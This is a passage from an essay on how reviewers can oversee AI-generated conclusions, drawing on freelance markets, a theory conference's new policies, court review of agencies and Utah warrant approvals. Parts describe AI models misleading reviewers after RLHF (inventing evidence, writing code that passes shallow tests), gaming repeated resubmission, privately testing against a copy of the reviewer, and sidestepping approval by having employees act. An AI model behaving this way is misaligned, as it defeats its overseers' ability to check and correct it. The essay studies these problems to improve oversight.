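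How much harm this did is less clear. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where written proposals carry no information, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the tool appeared, though they regard this as preliminary. These measures could also miss some harm, since a market can fill the same number of jobs at the same wages with less able people.

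Someone reviewing an AI system's work is in a worse position than these employers. Freelancers know something about their own ability and spend their own time on proposals. When an AI system produces a long analysis, the system may have information about how sound the conclusion is, but the company running it pays for the computing. The company's willingness to pay shows how much it values the conclusion, but it may know no more about the subject than the reviewer does.

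### Costs that remain

Experiments still cost money, even if writing about them does not. A company that believes its AI system has designed a useless drug has little reason to pay for a trial in 500 patients, so its decision to run one is some evidence that it thinks the drug could work, even before any results come in. The reviewer needs proof that the trial took place, because a system that can write a convincing analysis can also make up convincing data. A hospital's own records would be better evidence than the system's report. Simulated experiments offer less reassurance because they get cheaper as computing does.

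A reviewer could also rely on reputation. On Freelancer.com, the correlation between a worker's reputation score and being contacted rose by 22% after the AI tool arrived. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favor established workers over newcomers. A reviewer who relied on the reputations of AI developers would have the same bias, and would also have to decide how much one model's reputation should count for its successor. A developer whose last model was reliable has something to lose if the new one is not, but the new model may still lack the old one's abilities.

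A party can also expose itself to later refutation by publishing its work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts reporting an internal AI model's progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. The withdrawals don't show how many errors the collection contained, but they did embarrass OpenAI somewhat.

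Exposure of this kind has an advantage over explanations that take a lot of effort, because it mainly penalizes wrong conclusions. Suppose a company gains 2 when a reviewer approves a wrong conclusion and loses 10 if someone later refutes it. With a 30% chance of refutation, the company expects to lose 3, so it is better off withholding a conclusion it knows is wrong. With a 10% chance, it expects to lose only 1, so it will take the risk. The company loses nothing on a right conclusion unless someone refutes it by mistake. The arrangement therefore depends on how likely other people are to check the work, and how soon. Mathematicians can find a sign error within a day, but a wrong prediction about deaths from ozone could stand for decades.

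### A conference's response to cheap papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to restore several of these demands on authors' effort. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems they don't understand. The organizers feared a large number of submissions and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions. Another conference, ICLR, had received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

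For its 2027 meeting, STOC limits each author to five submissions, publishes every submission and requires authors to give their names. Authors may use AI in their research but must disclose substantial use. They must also send a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them appears on screen and explains the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* specify that production quality does not count and that a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

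The video resembles what Stephenson, in his theory, calls an "ignorance tax", the extra effort it takes to fake an explanation of a subject you don't understand. An author who understands a proof can record a talk about it in an afternoon. An author who got the proof from an AI system has to learn it first, or at least learn to sound convincing for half an hour. AI can help with the slides and presumably the script, so this extra effort will probably shrink as AI systems become better teachers.

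The video is evidence of how well the author understands the proof, which is a separate question from whether the proof is correct. A specialist can give an excellent talk about a proof with a subtle error. A correct proof found by AI could lose its place at STOC because its author explains it badly. STOC has a reason to accept that kind of mistake, since one of its purposes is to bring together people who can discuss their results. A reviewer who only wants to know whether a theorem is true would do better to ask for a proof that a computer can check.

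The limit of five mainly controls volume, but it also forces people to choose what to submit. Someone with 20 AI-written papers has to leave out 15, and will presumably keep the ones that seem strongest. A company could limit an AI system in the same way, for example by letting it mark only 100 of its 10,000 conclusions as certain. The marks would be informative if the system's goal were to mark correct conclusions, but a system with the goal of getting one particular wrong conclusion accepted would mark that one.

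The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the organizers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. Before the November video deadline, STOC's public list contained 1,665. Watching every video once would take roughly 550 to 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members if they divided the videos evenly. The organizers describe the rules as experiments. Authors will not learn the committee's decisions until February 2027.

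### Work the reviewer can see and work it cannot

Time spent preparing a talk is time not spent checking the proof. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, built a mathematical model of this problem with two players, an agency and an overseer such as a court:

1. The agency decides whether to propose a rule.
2. If it proposes one, it chooses how much effort to put into work that the overseer can see and how much into work that the overseer cannot see.
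3. The overseer observes only the visible effort and then approves or vetoes the rule. After a veto, the existing situation continues.

A court can see whether an agency held hearings, compiled a detailed record and answered comments, but it has more trouble telling how good the scientific analysis was or what officials learned from informal conversations. All of this work improves the rule, and both the court and the agency want a better one. But only the agency has to do the work, and each puts its own value on leaving things as they are.

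The overseer cannot observe quality directly. But it knows how much quality a given effort produces and how burdensome effort is for the agency, so it can infer how much hidden effort the agency will choose. It approves the rule if the resulting quality is at least as high as the value it places on the status quo.

Let *v* be visible effort and *h* hidden effort. Suppose the rule's quality is 8√*v* + 8√*h* and the agency's cost is (*v* + *h*)². Each additional unit of either kind of effort then improves the rule less than the one before and adds more to the cost. Suppose the overseer values the existing situation at 20.

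| Situation | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Agency's cost | Agency's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Overseer requires quality of 20 | 4.18 | 0.21 | 20 | 19.2 | 0.8 |
| Same quality with effort split evenly | 1.56 | 1.56 | 20 | 9.8 | 10.2 |

Review raises the quality of the rule from 16 to 20, but the agency gets there by quadrupling its visible work and cutting its hidden work by about four-fifths. Splitting effort evenly between the two would produce the same quality at half the cost, but the overseer can't accept an even split because it would have to trust the agency to do the hidden half. If the overseer approved the rule after seeing the visible half, 1.56 units, the agency would do best by putting in only 0.75 units of hidden effort, and the quality would be 16.9.

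Review can therefore prevent a rule that both sides could have accepted. If the agency valued the existing situation at 5, it would give up the rule instead of accepting a net gain of 0.8, even though the even split would have given it 10.2. The agency would gain from making its hidden work visible. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson prove that in their model doing so never hurts an agency and sometimes helps it, so they recommend making disclosure easier and overseers more expert instead of forcing agencies to disclose.

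### Laziness and divergent aims

Whether review helps the public depends on what is wrong with the agency. Suppose its staff are lazy but agree with the public about when a new rule is worthwhile. The public loses nothing when the staff work harder, so the rise in quality from 16 to 20 is all gain. The public would even want an overseer more hostile to new rules than the public itself, as long as the agency did not give up altogether.

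Suppose instead that the staff work hard enough but the agency wants to regulate in cases where the public does not. The public, like the overseer, values the existing situation at 20. It also loses other useful work when the agency spends effort on a rule. The agency does just enough to win approval, so the public gets a rule worth 20 in place of a situation already worth 20, and loses other work worth 19.2. It would have been better off with a ban on such rules. If the agency's first choice had been good enough to pass, review would have changed nothing, and the public would have done as well without it. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson call this kind of review "weakly dominated" because it never does better than the better of two simpler policies, a ban and no oversight, and sometimes does worse.

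This result depends on a mild kind of disagreement, which limits what it shows about using review to control AI systems with aims of their own. In the model, the agency and the public agree about what makes a rule better and disagree only about how good it must be to justify replacing the existing situation. Left alone, the agency strikes the balance between quality and cost that the public would choose if there had to be a rule, so pressure from an overseer can only upset that balance. An AI system with different aims might put its effort into making a conclusion worse for the reviewer. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson say their analysis may apply less well to an agency that mainly pursues goals its overseer finds objectionable. For an AI system like that, the model supports neither the claim that review is useless nor the more hopeful finding that it raises quality.

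The result also depends on how much the overseer knows. In Stephenson's 2006 theory, the agency knows how good a rule is but the court does not, so review can separate good rules from bad ones. In the 2007 model, the overseer can calculate the rule's quality from the visible effort, so there are no unknown good and bad cases to separate, and a ban or full discretion can do as well.

A reviewer of AI conclusions usually faces a mixture of right and wrong ones. In the earlier example, 9,000 of 10,000 conclusions were right, and the discerning reviewer caught 60% of the wrong ones while refusing 5% of the right ones. A ban would lose the 9,000 right conclusions, and approving everything would let through the 1,000 wrong ones. If we ignore the resources that review uses, the reviewer does better than both policies when approving a wrong conclusion does between 0.75 and about 21 times as much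 harm as approving a right one does good.

The model makes two other assumptions that fit AI poorly. It assumes that the public's loss comes from the agency's effort, but extra effort by an AI system may use very few resources. It also assumes that the overseer can only veto a rule, and it counts sending a rule back as a veto, but a company can change an AI system's instructions, inspect its saved work or replace it.

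The company can also set a demanding standard in advance and build it into the software that controls approvals. The overseer in the model cannot do this, because it has no reason to refuse a rule that is even slightly better than the existing situation. A binding standard would counter laziness by forcing the agency to do more. It would not fix review when aims diverge, because the public then bears the burden of the additional work.

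AI systems are also likely to shift their effort toward work that reviewers can see. A reviewer can easily see how long an analysis is, how many sources it cites and whether it answers each objection. It is harder to see whether the system looked for evidence against its conclusion or repeated its calculations. A company could make some of that work visible by giving the reviewer a record of what the system did. Otherwise, a reviewer who rewards long, thorough-looking reports may get them from a system that does less of the checking needed to make them right.

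### Training on human approval

Developers can produce this shift without intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this training makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

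The researchers used small models that are long out of date. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgments and did not say whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

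Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the source of the ratings, but it barely changed how many were correct. Reviewers also became worse at judging answers. In one version of the reading task, they approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. At those rates, approvals of the 1,000 wrong conclusions in the earlier example would rise from 410 to 651.

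In a pilot study for the programming task, reviewers wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. After training, the model wrote programs that passed the reviewers' tests but failed on harder cases. The programs also contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for and were harder to read. On the reading task, the model learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. The researchers had not designed any of the rewards to encourage misleading answers.

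Three minutes is very little time to check a long passage, and a patient reviewer would have caught more, but people who review AI systems at work are often short of time too. The researchers also tried a method that looks for deception in a model's internal activity. In earlier work it detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but here it did no better than chance. A test that works on models built to deceive may therefore miss a model that has only learned what reviewers like.

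The later training experiments by Zhou and by Kenton and colleagues showed similar behavior when AI models replaced the human judges, although adding a critic limited it.

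## What happens after a refusal

A reviewer who suspects that an argument is persuasive but wrong can refuse it without knowing the right answer. A veto suits a weak reviewer because noticing a gap in an argument takes less knowledge than filling it. When the Supreme Court sent the seatbelt decision back to NHTSA, for example, the justices only had to conclude that the agency had not justified its decision. They did not have to estimate how many drivers would leave automatic belts connected.

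A refusal leaves the question open, and courts normally return it to the agency, which is called remand. Daugirdas (2005) explains that an agency whose rule a court has struck down can reissue the same rule with a better justification, write a different one, or give up. Courts take care not to favor any of these options. If the judges have refused a sound policy, the agency can bring it back with the missing reasons.

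Remand also gives the agency time, which can hurt the person who won in court. Walker (2014) found that some appeals courts refuse to remand even though the Supreme Court has told them to. They seem to refuse when they believe the challenger deserves relief but would lose it through delay or be overlooked in the process. Walker would prefer them to remand and stay involved in other ways.

### What applies in the meantime

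A court that remands a rule must also decide whether the rule stays in force while the agency reconsiders. It can vacate the rule, meaning set it aside, or remand without vacating. Since 1993 the D.C. Circuit has weighed how much doubt the error casts on the agency's choice against the disruption of vacating a rule that the agency might later reinstate.

*Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand* (Glicksman and Hammond, 2017) describes a case in which the Supreme Court held in 2015 that EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. Most of the electric utilities that had challenged the rule then asked the appeals court to leave it in force, because they had already invested in pollution controls and were recovering the money. The court agreed, and EPA reissued the rule within months, using cost data it already had.

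An agency has less reason to hurry when its rule remains in force. After another remand without a deadline, EPA took 15 years to reissue a set of clean air regulations. If the court sets the rule aside, the agency may turn to other work and never replace it. Glicksman and Hammond suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that without a specific, enforceable order, agencies have almost as much freedom after a remand as they had before they first acted.

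The safer interim arrangement is sometimes the one less likely to be right. Suppose a reviewer thinks a rule has a 70% chance of being right. Over a year, suspending the rule would do 10 units of harm if it is right, and enforcing it would do 30 if it is wrong. The expected harm is 7 units from suspending the rule and 9 from enforcing it, so the reviewer should suspend it even though it is probably right.

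The same question arises with an AI system already in use. If the system sets the alarm limits on hospital monitors and a doctor rejects its explanation for today's limits, turning off the alarms would be worse than keeping imperfect ones. The hospital should decide beforehand which limits apply after a refusal, such as the last ones a doctor approved.

Agencies sometimes ask for a remand themselves. Revesz (2018) warns in *Voluntary Remands* that courts routinely grant these requests even though they invite opportunism and political manipulation. An agency that expects to lose can end the case before the judges rule against it. An AI system could similarly withdraw a conclusion as soon as the reviewer asks an awkward question, then submit it later to someone else.

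### What agencies did after losing

Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, pointed out that legal scholars usually assume a court's ruling controls what the agency does next. Jordan (2000), in *Ossification Revisited*, examined what happened to rules that the D.C. Circuit remanded between 1985 and 1995. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, report that he counted 61 remands and only five cases in which the agency failed to recover at least part of its policy. Agencies often succeeded fairly quickly by explaining the rule again.

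The 92% recovery rate does not show whether review worked, because it does not show how many of the remanded policies were sound. The agencies may have been overcoming mistaken vetoes of sound policies, or learning to defend unsound ones better. Because it counts policies recovered "at least partly", the rate also combines agencies that kept a whole rule with those that had to give up some of it.

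Even a successful second attempt takes time. Daugirdas cites a finding that agencies needed 17 months on average to complete their work after a remand, not counting any further litigation.

Repeated refusal sometimes changes the answer. Chevron laid off a group of oil workers in Roosevelt, Utah, in October 1999, and they asked the Labor Department to certify them for aid. By the time the department defended its answer after a first remand, it had taken at least seven "bites at the apple," according to the U.S. Court of International Trade (2003). In a later opinion that year, the court noted that the department had certified the workers after a second remand, following a wait of about four years.

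### Whether the threat of refusal stops agencies from acting

The possibility of refusal also affects decisions that no court sees. In 1990 E. Donald Elliott, the critic of "no look" review, described federal rulemaking as "ossified". Thomas McGarity developed the idea in a 1992 article, arguing that agencies had to make a "Herculean effort" to assemble a record and write an explanation that would satisfy judges. As a result, he argued, they regulated too little and too slowly, abandoned proposals, and looked for ways around the rulemaking process.

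Uncertainty about judicial review also adds to an agency's work. Seidenfeld (1997), in *Demystifying Deossification*, explains that an agency cannot know in advance which issues a court will think need a long answer, so it analyzes even those it considers peripheral. Suppose preparing a rule takes effort worth 6 units, and the rule is worth 10 if it survives in court. An agency certain of winning would gain 4. With a 50% chance of losing, it would expect to lose 1, so it would do better not to prepare the rule, even if the rule is a good one.

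In the best-known example, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that NHTSA retreated from writing safety standards for new cars and came to rely almost entirely on recalls of cars already on the road. A recall can fix a known defect but cannot require a new safety feature in future cars. Yackee and Yackee report that NHTSA had lost six of twelve court cases about its rules but only one about a recall. The courts' refusals had pushed the agency toward work that was easier to defend, whether or not it saved more lives.

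Yackee and Yackee tested whether this had happened more widely. They collected 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990, on subjects such as endangered species, grazing and national parks. They compared the years through 1975 with later years, when rulemaking had supposedly ossified.

| Interior Department rules | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final | 89% | 88% |
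| Final rules finished within about 200 days of the proposal | 80% | 40% |
| Final rules finished within a year | 90% | 65% |
| Average length of a final National Park Service rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50% more rules per year in the later period, and fewer than 1% of all the rules took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for widespread ossification was fairly weak. They also cited Connor Raso's count for five other agencies, which found only about eight significant guidance documents for every hundred rules. That suggests agencies were not replacing rules with informal instructions on a large scale.

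Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had tested the wrong claim. He thinks ossification affects only the hundred or so high-stakes rules issued each year, and he concedes that he and others had described it too broadly. He also objects to the comparison of periods, because courts were already imposing heavy demands before 1975 and the Supreme Court removed some of them in 1973 and 1978. He adds that measuring from the published proposal leaves out most of the work, citing a study of 90 EPA rulemakings in which the agency spent an average of four years preparing a proposal and a year and a half finishing the rule.

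These are strong objections to using Interior's rules to clear the courts of blame, but Pierce's own evidence is weaker. He acknowledges that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of high-stakes rules. He notes that EPA met only 17% of 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act, but Congress may have asked for more rules than it funded. His most striking comparison is with a steamboat safety board that Congress set up in 1852. No court could review the board's actions, and within five years it had done what was needed to cut boiler explosions by 80%. But one success doesn't show how unreviewed agencies usually perform, and even this board had to give reasons for each action.

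The deterrent effect therefore seems real at NHTSA and plausible for other controversial rules, but there is little sign of it in routine ones. Some of the delay may also have led to better work. In 1959 the Park Service could finish a rule by stating that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without revealing whether anyone had objected. In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words summarizing and answering comments on a rule about structures and signs in a park near the White House. Readers can check these longer answers, though they are not necessarily better. Seidenfeld gives more direct evidence that expected review changes what agencies do. Courts enforce a requirement that environmental studies consider all reasonable alternatives, and he reports that agencies have thoroughly examined some they might otherwise never have considered.

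### When another attempt costs almost nothing

An AI system can rewrite a rejected analysis in minutes, so a refusal does little to prevent it from resubmitting. If a wrong conclusion has a 10% chance of getting past the reviewer on each submission, and the system submits it ten times with independent results, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Resubmission also gets some wrongly refused conclusions accepted, which makes a complete ban unattractive. In the earlier example, the discerning reviewer refused 60% of 1,000 wrong conclusions and 5% of 9,000 right ones. The table shows what happens if the system resubmits every refused conclusion without changing its substance and the reviewer judges each attempt afresh.

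| Attempts allowed | Wrong conclusions approved | Right conclusions never approved | Wrong among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 450 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 640 | 23 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 784 | 1 | 8.0% |
| 5 | 922 | 0 | 9.3% |
| 10 | 994 | 0 | 9.9% |

A second attempt saves about 427 right conclusions and lets in 240 wrong ones, while a third saves only about 21 more right conclusions and lets in another 144 wrong ones. After ten attempts, the result is almost the same as approving everything. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a reviewer who misses an error once may miss it again, but the main benefit of resubmission still comes early.

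A low limit on attempts is useful, but someone has to decide what counts as the same conclusion. A system that proposes an ozone limit of 60 parts per billion, and after a refusal proposes 60.1, has not produced a new answer. The reviewer should count attempts at each question, including withdrawn ones, instead of comparing texts. If the reviewer is an AI model, the system must not have access to a copy of it. Otherwise, the system could privately test a hundred versions on the copy and submit only the one that passed.

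A record of refusals helps the reviewer judge how likely a resubmitted conclusion is to be wrong. In the example, a conclusion has a 10% chance of being wrong before any review. The chance rises to 57% after one refusal, because 600 of the 1,050 refused conclusions are wrong, and to 94% after two. A reviewer who doesn't know about the refusals would treat the third attempt like any other conclusion. With the record, the reviewer can ask what has changed since the last attempt and send the conclusion to an outside specialist if only the wording has.

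The reviewer can also make the test stricter after each refusal. Suppose a wrong conclusion has at most a 5% chance of passing the first test, 2.5% the second, 1.25% the third, and so on. Then the chance that a wrong conclusion ever passes stays below 10%, however many times the system tries. Right conclusions will also fail the later tests more often, unless the reviewer makes those tests stricter by checking more of the work instead of demanding more impressive arguments.

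Explaining a refusal is harder with an AI system than with an agency, because a system that knows which assumption the reviewer doubted can correct that assumption or learn to hide it. The reviewer can tell the system what was wrong and then use different spot checks on the next attempt, so that fixing only the part that failed is not enough to pass.

### When a weak overseer should block an action

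*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way for several weak overseers to decide when to stop a stronger AI agent. The method requires a cautious default action that is always available, such as doing nothing or asking a person. The overseers only have to score each option, not agree on the best one, and the method measures how far those scores differ from their scores for the default.

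1. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each one is.
2. Each overseer scores every action and the default. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of the default, ignoring whether each difference is positive or negative.
3. The method multiplies the penalty by a number called λ, which represents the current level of caution, and subtracts the result from the agent's rating. The action with the highest remaining score goes ahead.
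4. After seeing whether the action did harm, the method raises or lowers λ.

Suppose a coding agent rates installing an update at 10 and doing nothing at 0, and the update has a penalty of 4. If λ is 2, the update scores 10 − 2 × 4 = 2 and the agent installs it. If λ is 3, the update scores −2 and the agent does nothing.

The last step adds *η*(*ℓ* − *α*) to λ. The term *ℓ* is 1 after a harmful action and 0 after a harmless one, *α* is the rate of harm people will tolerate, and *η* scales the adjustment. If *α* is 5% and *η* is 1, λ rises by 0.95 after a harmful action and falls by 0.05 after a harmless one, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful one.

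This rule limits the long-run rate of harm, even if the agent is trying to cause harm. Over *T* actions, the share of harmful actions equals *α* plus the total change in λ divided by *ηT*. λ can't grow forever, because above some level the agent always chooses the default, and λ then falls if the default is harmless. If λ starts at 0 and the agent always chooses the default once λ reaches 10, at most 6.1% of the first 1,000 actions can do harm, and this limit approaches 5% as the agent continues.

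Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, with a strong agent they had deliberately misaligned. Weaker overseers constrained it. In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games that offer unethical ways to win, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's reward. In both tests, the violation rate came close to the chosen target.

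The method depends on someone noticing harm after it happens, which a weak reviewer may be unable to do. If an agent plants a security flaw that nobody discovers, the method records the action as harmless and becomes less cautious. It also controls average harm, so it suits an agent that makes many small decisions better than one that could cause a disaster with a single action. Finally, it needs a safe default, and doing nothing is safe for an optional software update but not for the hospital alarms.

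### The price of refusing right answers

An overseer who blocks too much can waste most of a good system's value. In the earlier example, when 99% of the 10,000 conclusions were right, the discerning reviewer refused 495 right ones and 60 wrong ones. Those refusals are worthwhile only if approving a wrong conclusion does more than 8.25 times as much harm as refusing a right one.

The harm of refusing a right conclusion depends on what happens next. If the refusal is final, people lose the conclusion's whole benefit. If the system can try again, they may lose only the time until the next attempt. That delay averaged 17 months for agencies but could be an hour for an AI system, so a reviewer can send an AI's work back more readily than a court can send back an agency's. An hour can still matter, for example when attackers are already exploiting the flaw that a proposed software patch would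 fix. Each new attempt also takes up the reviewer's time.

If developers train an AI system to avoid having its proposals refused, refusals can change its behavior as they changed NHTSA's. The system may then propose only conclusions that the reviewer already expects, or turn to actions that need no approval. An agent that needs permission to change a company's database might instead write instructions for an employee to change it. The reviewer would see fewer bad proposals, but the company would be no safer unless someone also checked the instructions.

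False vetoes are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the right conclusions. A weak reviewer will tend to refuse the ones that seem strange, including many that people could not have reached without the system. Suppose 500 of the 9,900 right conclusions are surprising, and 400 of the 495 false vetoes fall on them. The reviewer then refuses only 5% of all the right conclusions but 80% of the surprising ones. It would be better to respond to a first refusal of a surprising conclusion with a stronger test, such as an experiment or an independent recalculation, than to reject the conclusion because it surprised the reviewer.

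## When review becomes routine approval

A reviewer can avoid all mistaken refusals by approving everything. Few reviewers set out to do this, but those who handle many cases in little time can come close, and no one can detect this from their approval rates alone. The best measurements come from Utah, where a computer system recorded to the second how long judges spent on police requests for search warrants.

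### Three minutes for a search warrant

Under the U.S. Constitution, a search warrant requires "probable cause", meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A police officer sets out the grounds in a sworn statement called an affidavit, and a neutral judge decides whether they are enough. The judge knows more law than the officer but much less about the case.

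*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyzed 33,465 electronic warrant applications that more than 3,200 Utah officers filed between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges approved 93% at the first submission and 98% eventually, not counting applications that officers withdrew. Judges took a median of three minutes from opening an application to deciding on it, and one in ten reviews took a minute or less. Electronic forms probably don't explain the speed, because researchers who watched 84 warrant proceedings in 1980 recorded a median of two minutes and 12 seconds.

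De Figueiredo and colleagues compared these times with the length of the affidavits. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read, but the median approval took two minutes and 50 seconds. Judges may read faster than most people, but even at 650 words a minute, a substantial share of the approvals came too quickly for the judge to have read the whole text. The researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the affidavits they approved.

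Judges who saw the early results objected that many applications need little attention. Requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood are nearly identical, some applications are almost copies of others, and a judge who has refused an application before may only need to look at what is different. The researchers removed each of these groups in turn, and the median hardly changed.

| Approved warrants included | Median review time |
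|---|---|
| All | 2 min 50 s |
| Without drunk-driving cases | 3 min 11 s |
| Without close copies of other affidavits | 2 min 38 s |
| First submissions only | 2 min 53 s |

In the judges' defense, about half of a typical affidavit consists of standard wording, the officer's qualifications and similar material. The part that states the facts had a median length of 465 words, which an average adult can read in two minutes. A typical approval therefore left enough time to read the part that matters most, but the fastest approvals did not. Among 1,863 warrants that judges approved within a minute, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions, the median review took 43 seconds and the median statement of facts had 438 words. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time raid that the officer had justified in nearly 2,700 words.

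The researchers also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the recorded times include any interruptions during a review. The researchers removed only the 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours, and the remaining long interruptions could hide a real relationship among ordinary reviews. Length did predict time when the researchers accounted for other differences between cases. Interruptions do not weaken the comparison with reading speeds, since they make judges look slower than they were.

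### What the approval rate leaves out

An approval rate such as Utah's 98% could reflect careless judges or good applications. Officers learn what judges accept and have little reason to submit applications they expect to fail. De Figueiredo and colleagues had no independent standard for deciding which applications deserved approval, and they could not read the refused ones because the state did not keep them. Judges also disagree about how much certainty probable cause requires. When researchers asked 166 judges in 1982, the answers ranged from 10% to 90%.

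The researchers therefore read 231 approved applications chosen at random. Most seemed adequate, but several did not. In one case, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would show. The researchers also read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One, approved in 39 seconds, named no person or address, so on its face it let police seize anyone's rose gold iPhone if it had a clear case and a broken screen protector. These examples show that review sometimes failed, but not how often.

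Differences between judges' approval rates give a rough minimum for the number of mistakes they make. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly every application and others fewer than 80%. Suppose one judge would approve 99 of a given 100 applications and another would approve 79. They disagree about at least 20, and one of them is wrong each time, so together they make at least 20 mistakes. This calculation does not require knowing the right answers, but it does not show which judge made the mistakes. In Utah the comparison is only approximate, because judges did not receive applications at random. Several officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application until a more favorable judge came on duty.

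These differences also show that some judges were really reviewing the applications. Judges who had once been prosecutors took about two minutes longer than others and were less likely to approve. The researchers had expected the opposite. Former prosecutors may know where the weak points are because they have prepared warrant applications or defended them in court.

### Agencies that win 92% of the time

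The Supreme Court's record with federal agencies resembles Utah's with the police. Gersen and Vermeule counted 64 cases from the Court's 1982 term onward in which it decided whether an agency had acted arbitrarily. Agencies won all but five, or 92%. Adding three cases that an agency lost partly for acting arbitrarily and partly for misreading a statute lowers the figure to 88%.

Gersen and Vermeule think the justices are deferential, but agencies could also win because they expect review and so do good work. They could also win because of which cases reach the Supreme Court. When an agency loses in an appeals court, it usually needs the consent of the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer in the Supreme Court, before it can ask the justices to hear the case. Suppose appeals courts strike down 100 agency decisions, 30 of them mistakenly, and the Solicitor General takes 25 cases to the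 Supreme Court, all from those 30. Even if the justices examined every case strictly, the agencies would win all 25.

Gersen and Vermeule discuss this problem and reply with a survey by the law professor David Zaring, who found that agencies win about 70% of their cases whatever test the court applies. If judges really looked harder under stricter tests, one might expect agencies to lose more often under them. But selection could also explain the steady 70%. When a test becomes stricter, agencies prepare more carefully and settle their weak cases, so the cases that reach a decision may be about as close as before.

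The justices' opinions are better evidence than how often agencies win. Gersen and Vermeule point out that the Court has repeatedly rebuked lower courts for demanding too much, and that agencies have mostly lost when they refused to act or used a rule with no connection to the statute's purpose. That supports their claim that the Court was deferential in those years, but it doesn't show that the Court would have approved whatever agencies did. Their count also ended before the Court ruled against agencies in the census and smog disputes.

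### When politics decides what fails

Reviewers can reject many conclusions without checking whether they are right. In *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, Sunstein and Miles (2008) summarize their study of appeals court rulings from 1996 to 2006 on whether the EPA or the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and workers, had acted arbitrarily or without enough evidence. They generally classed an agency decision as liberal if a company challenged it and as conservative if a union or public interest group did.

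| Judges appointed by | Votes to uphold liberal decisions | Votes to uphold conservative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic presidents | 71% | 56% |
| Republican presidents | 58% | 72% |

Both groups voted to overturn more than a quarter of the decisions, so neither was rubber-stamping, but they voted to overturn different ones. If the agencies' liberal or conservative decisions in those years really were weaker, that might justify one group's pattern of votes, but not both. If the two groups heard similar cases, their error rates on liberal decisions must add up to at least 13 percentage points, by the same reasoning as for the Utah judges.

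Appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three. When presidents of one party had appointed all three judges, the gap between liberal and conservative decisions was 23 points for Democratic appointees and 28 for Republican ones, much larger than on mixed panels. Sunstein and Miles suspect that like-minded judges push one another toward more extreme positions, while a colleague from the other side brings up arguments they would otherwise miss.

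A judge who cannot tell whether a technical decision is sound may fall back on political instinct, which would explain the pattern. But Strauss (2008), in *Overseers or "The Deciders"*, gives reasons to doubt that the study shows this. He objects that labor cases outnumber EPA cases in the data by twelve to one, although Gersen and Vermeule's count, 554 labor cases out of 653, is closer to six to one. Labor cases often turn on everyday facts, such as whether a company fired a union organizer soon after learning of his activities. Judges can follow them without knowing any science, and Strauss doubts that hard look review plays any role in them. If politics influences judges even in cases they understand well, a lack of expertise cannot be the whole explanation. Expertise may matter more in technical cases, but the study contains relatively few of them.

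Strauss also argues that close review improves an agency's work before any judge votes. He quotes William Pedersen, an EPA official who wrote in 1975 that the agency's upper ranks did not examine the technical details of its rules, but courts did. The prospect of court review gave employees who cared about sound reasoning "a lever with which to move those who do not." An agency does not know which judges it will get, so it cannot tailor its science to their politics. Review could still improve the agency's work even if politics influenced the judges' votes, as long as the judges also punished bad reasoning. But Strauss relies on one official's account, and nobody has measured how large the benefit is.

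### People who approve what a machine proposes

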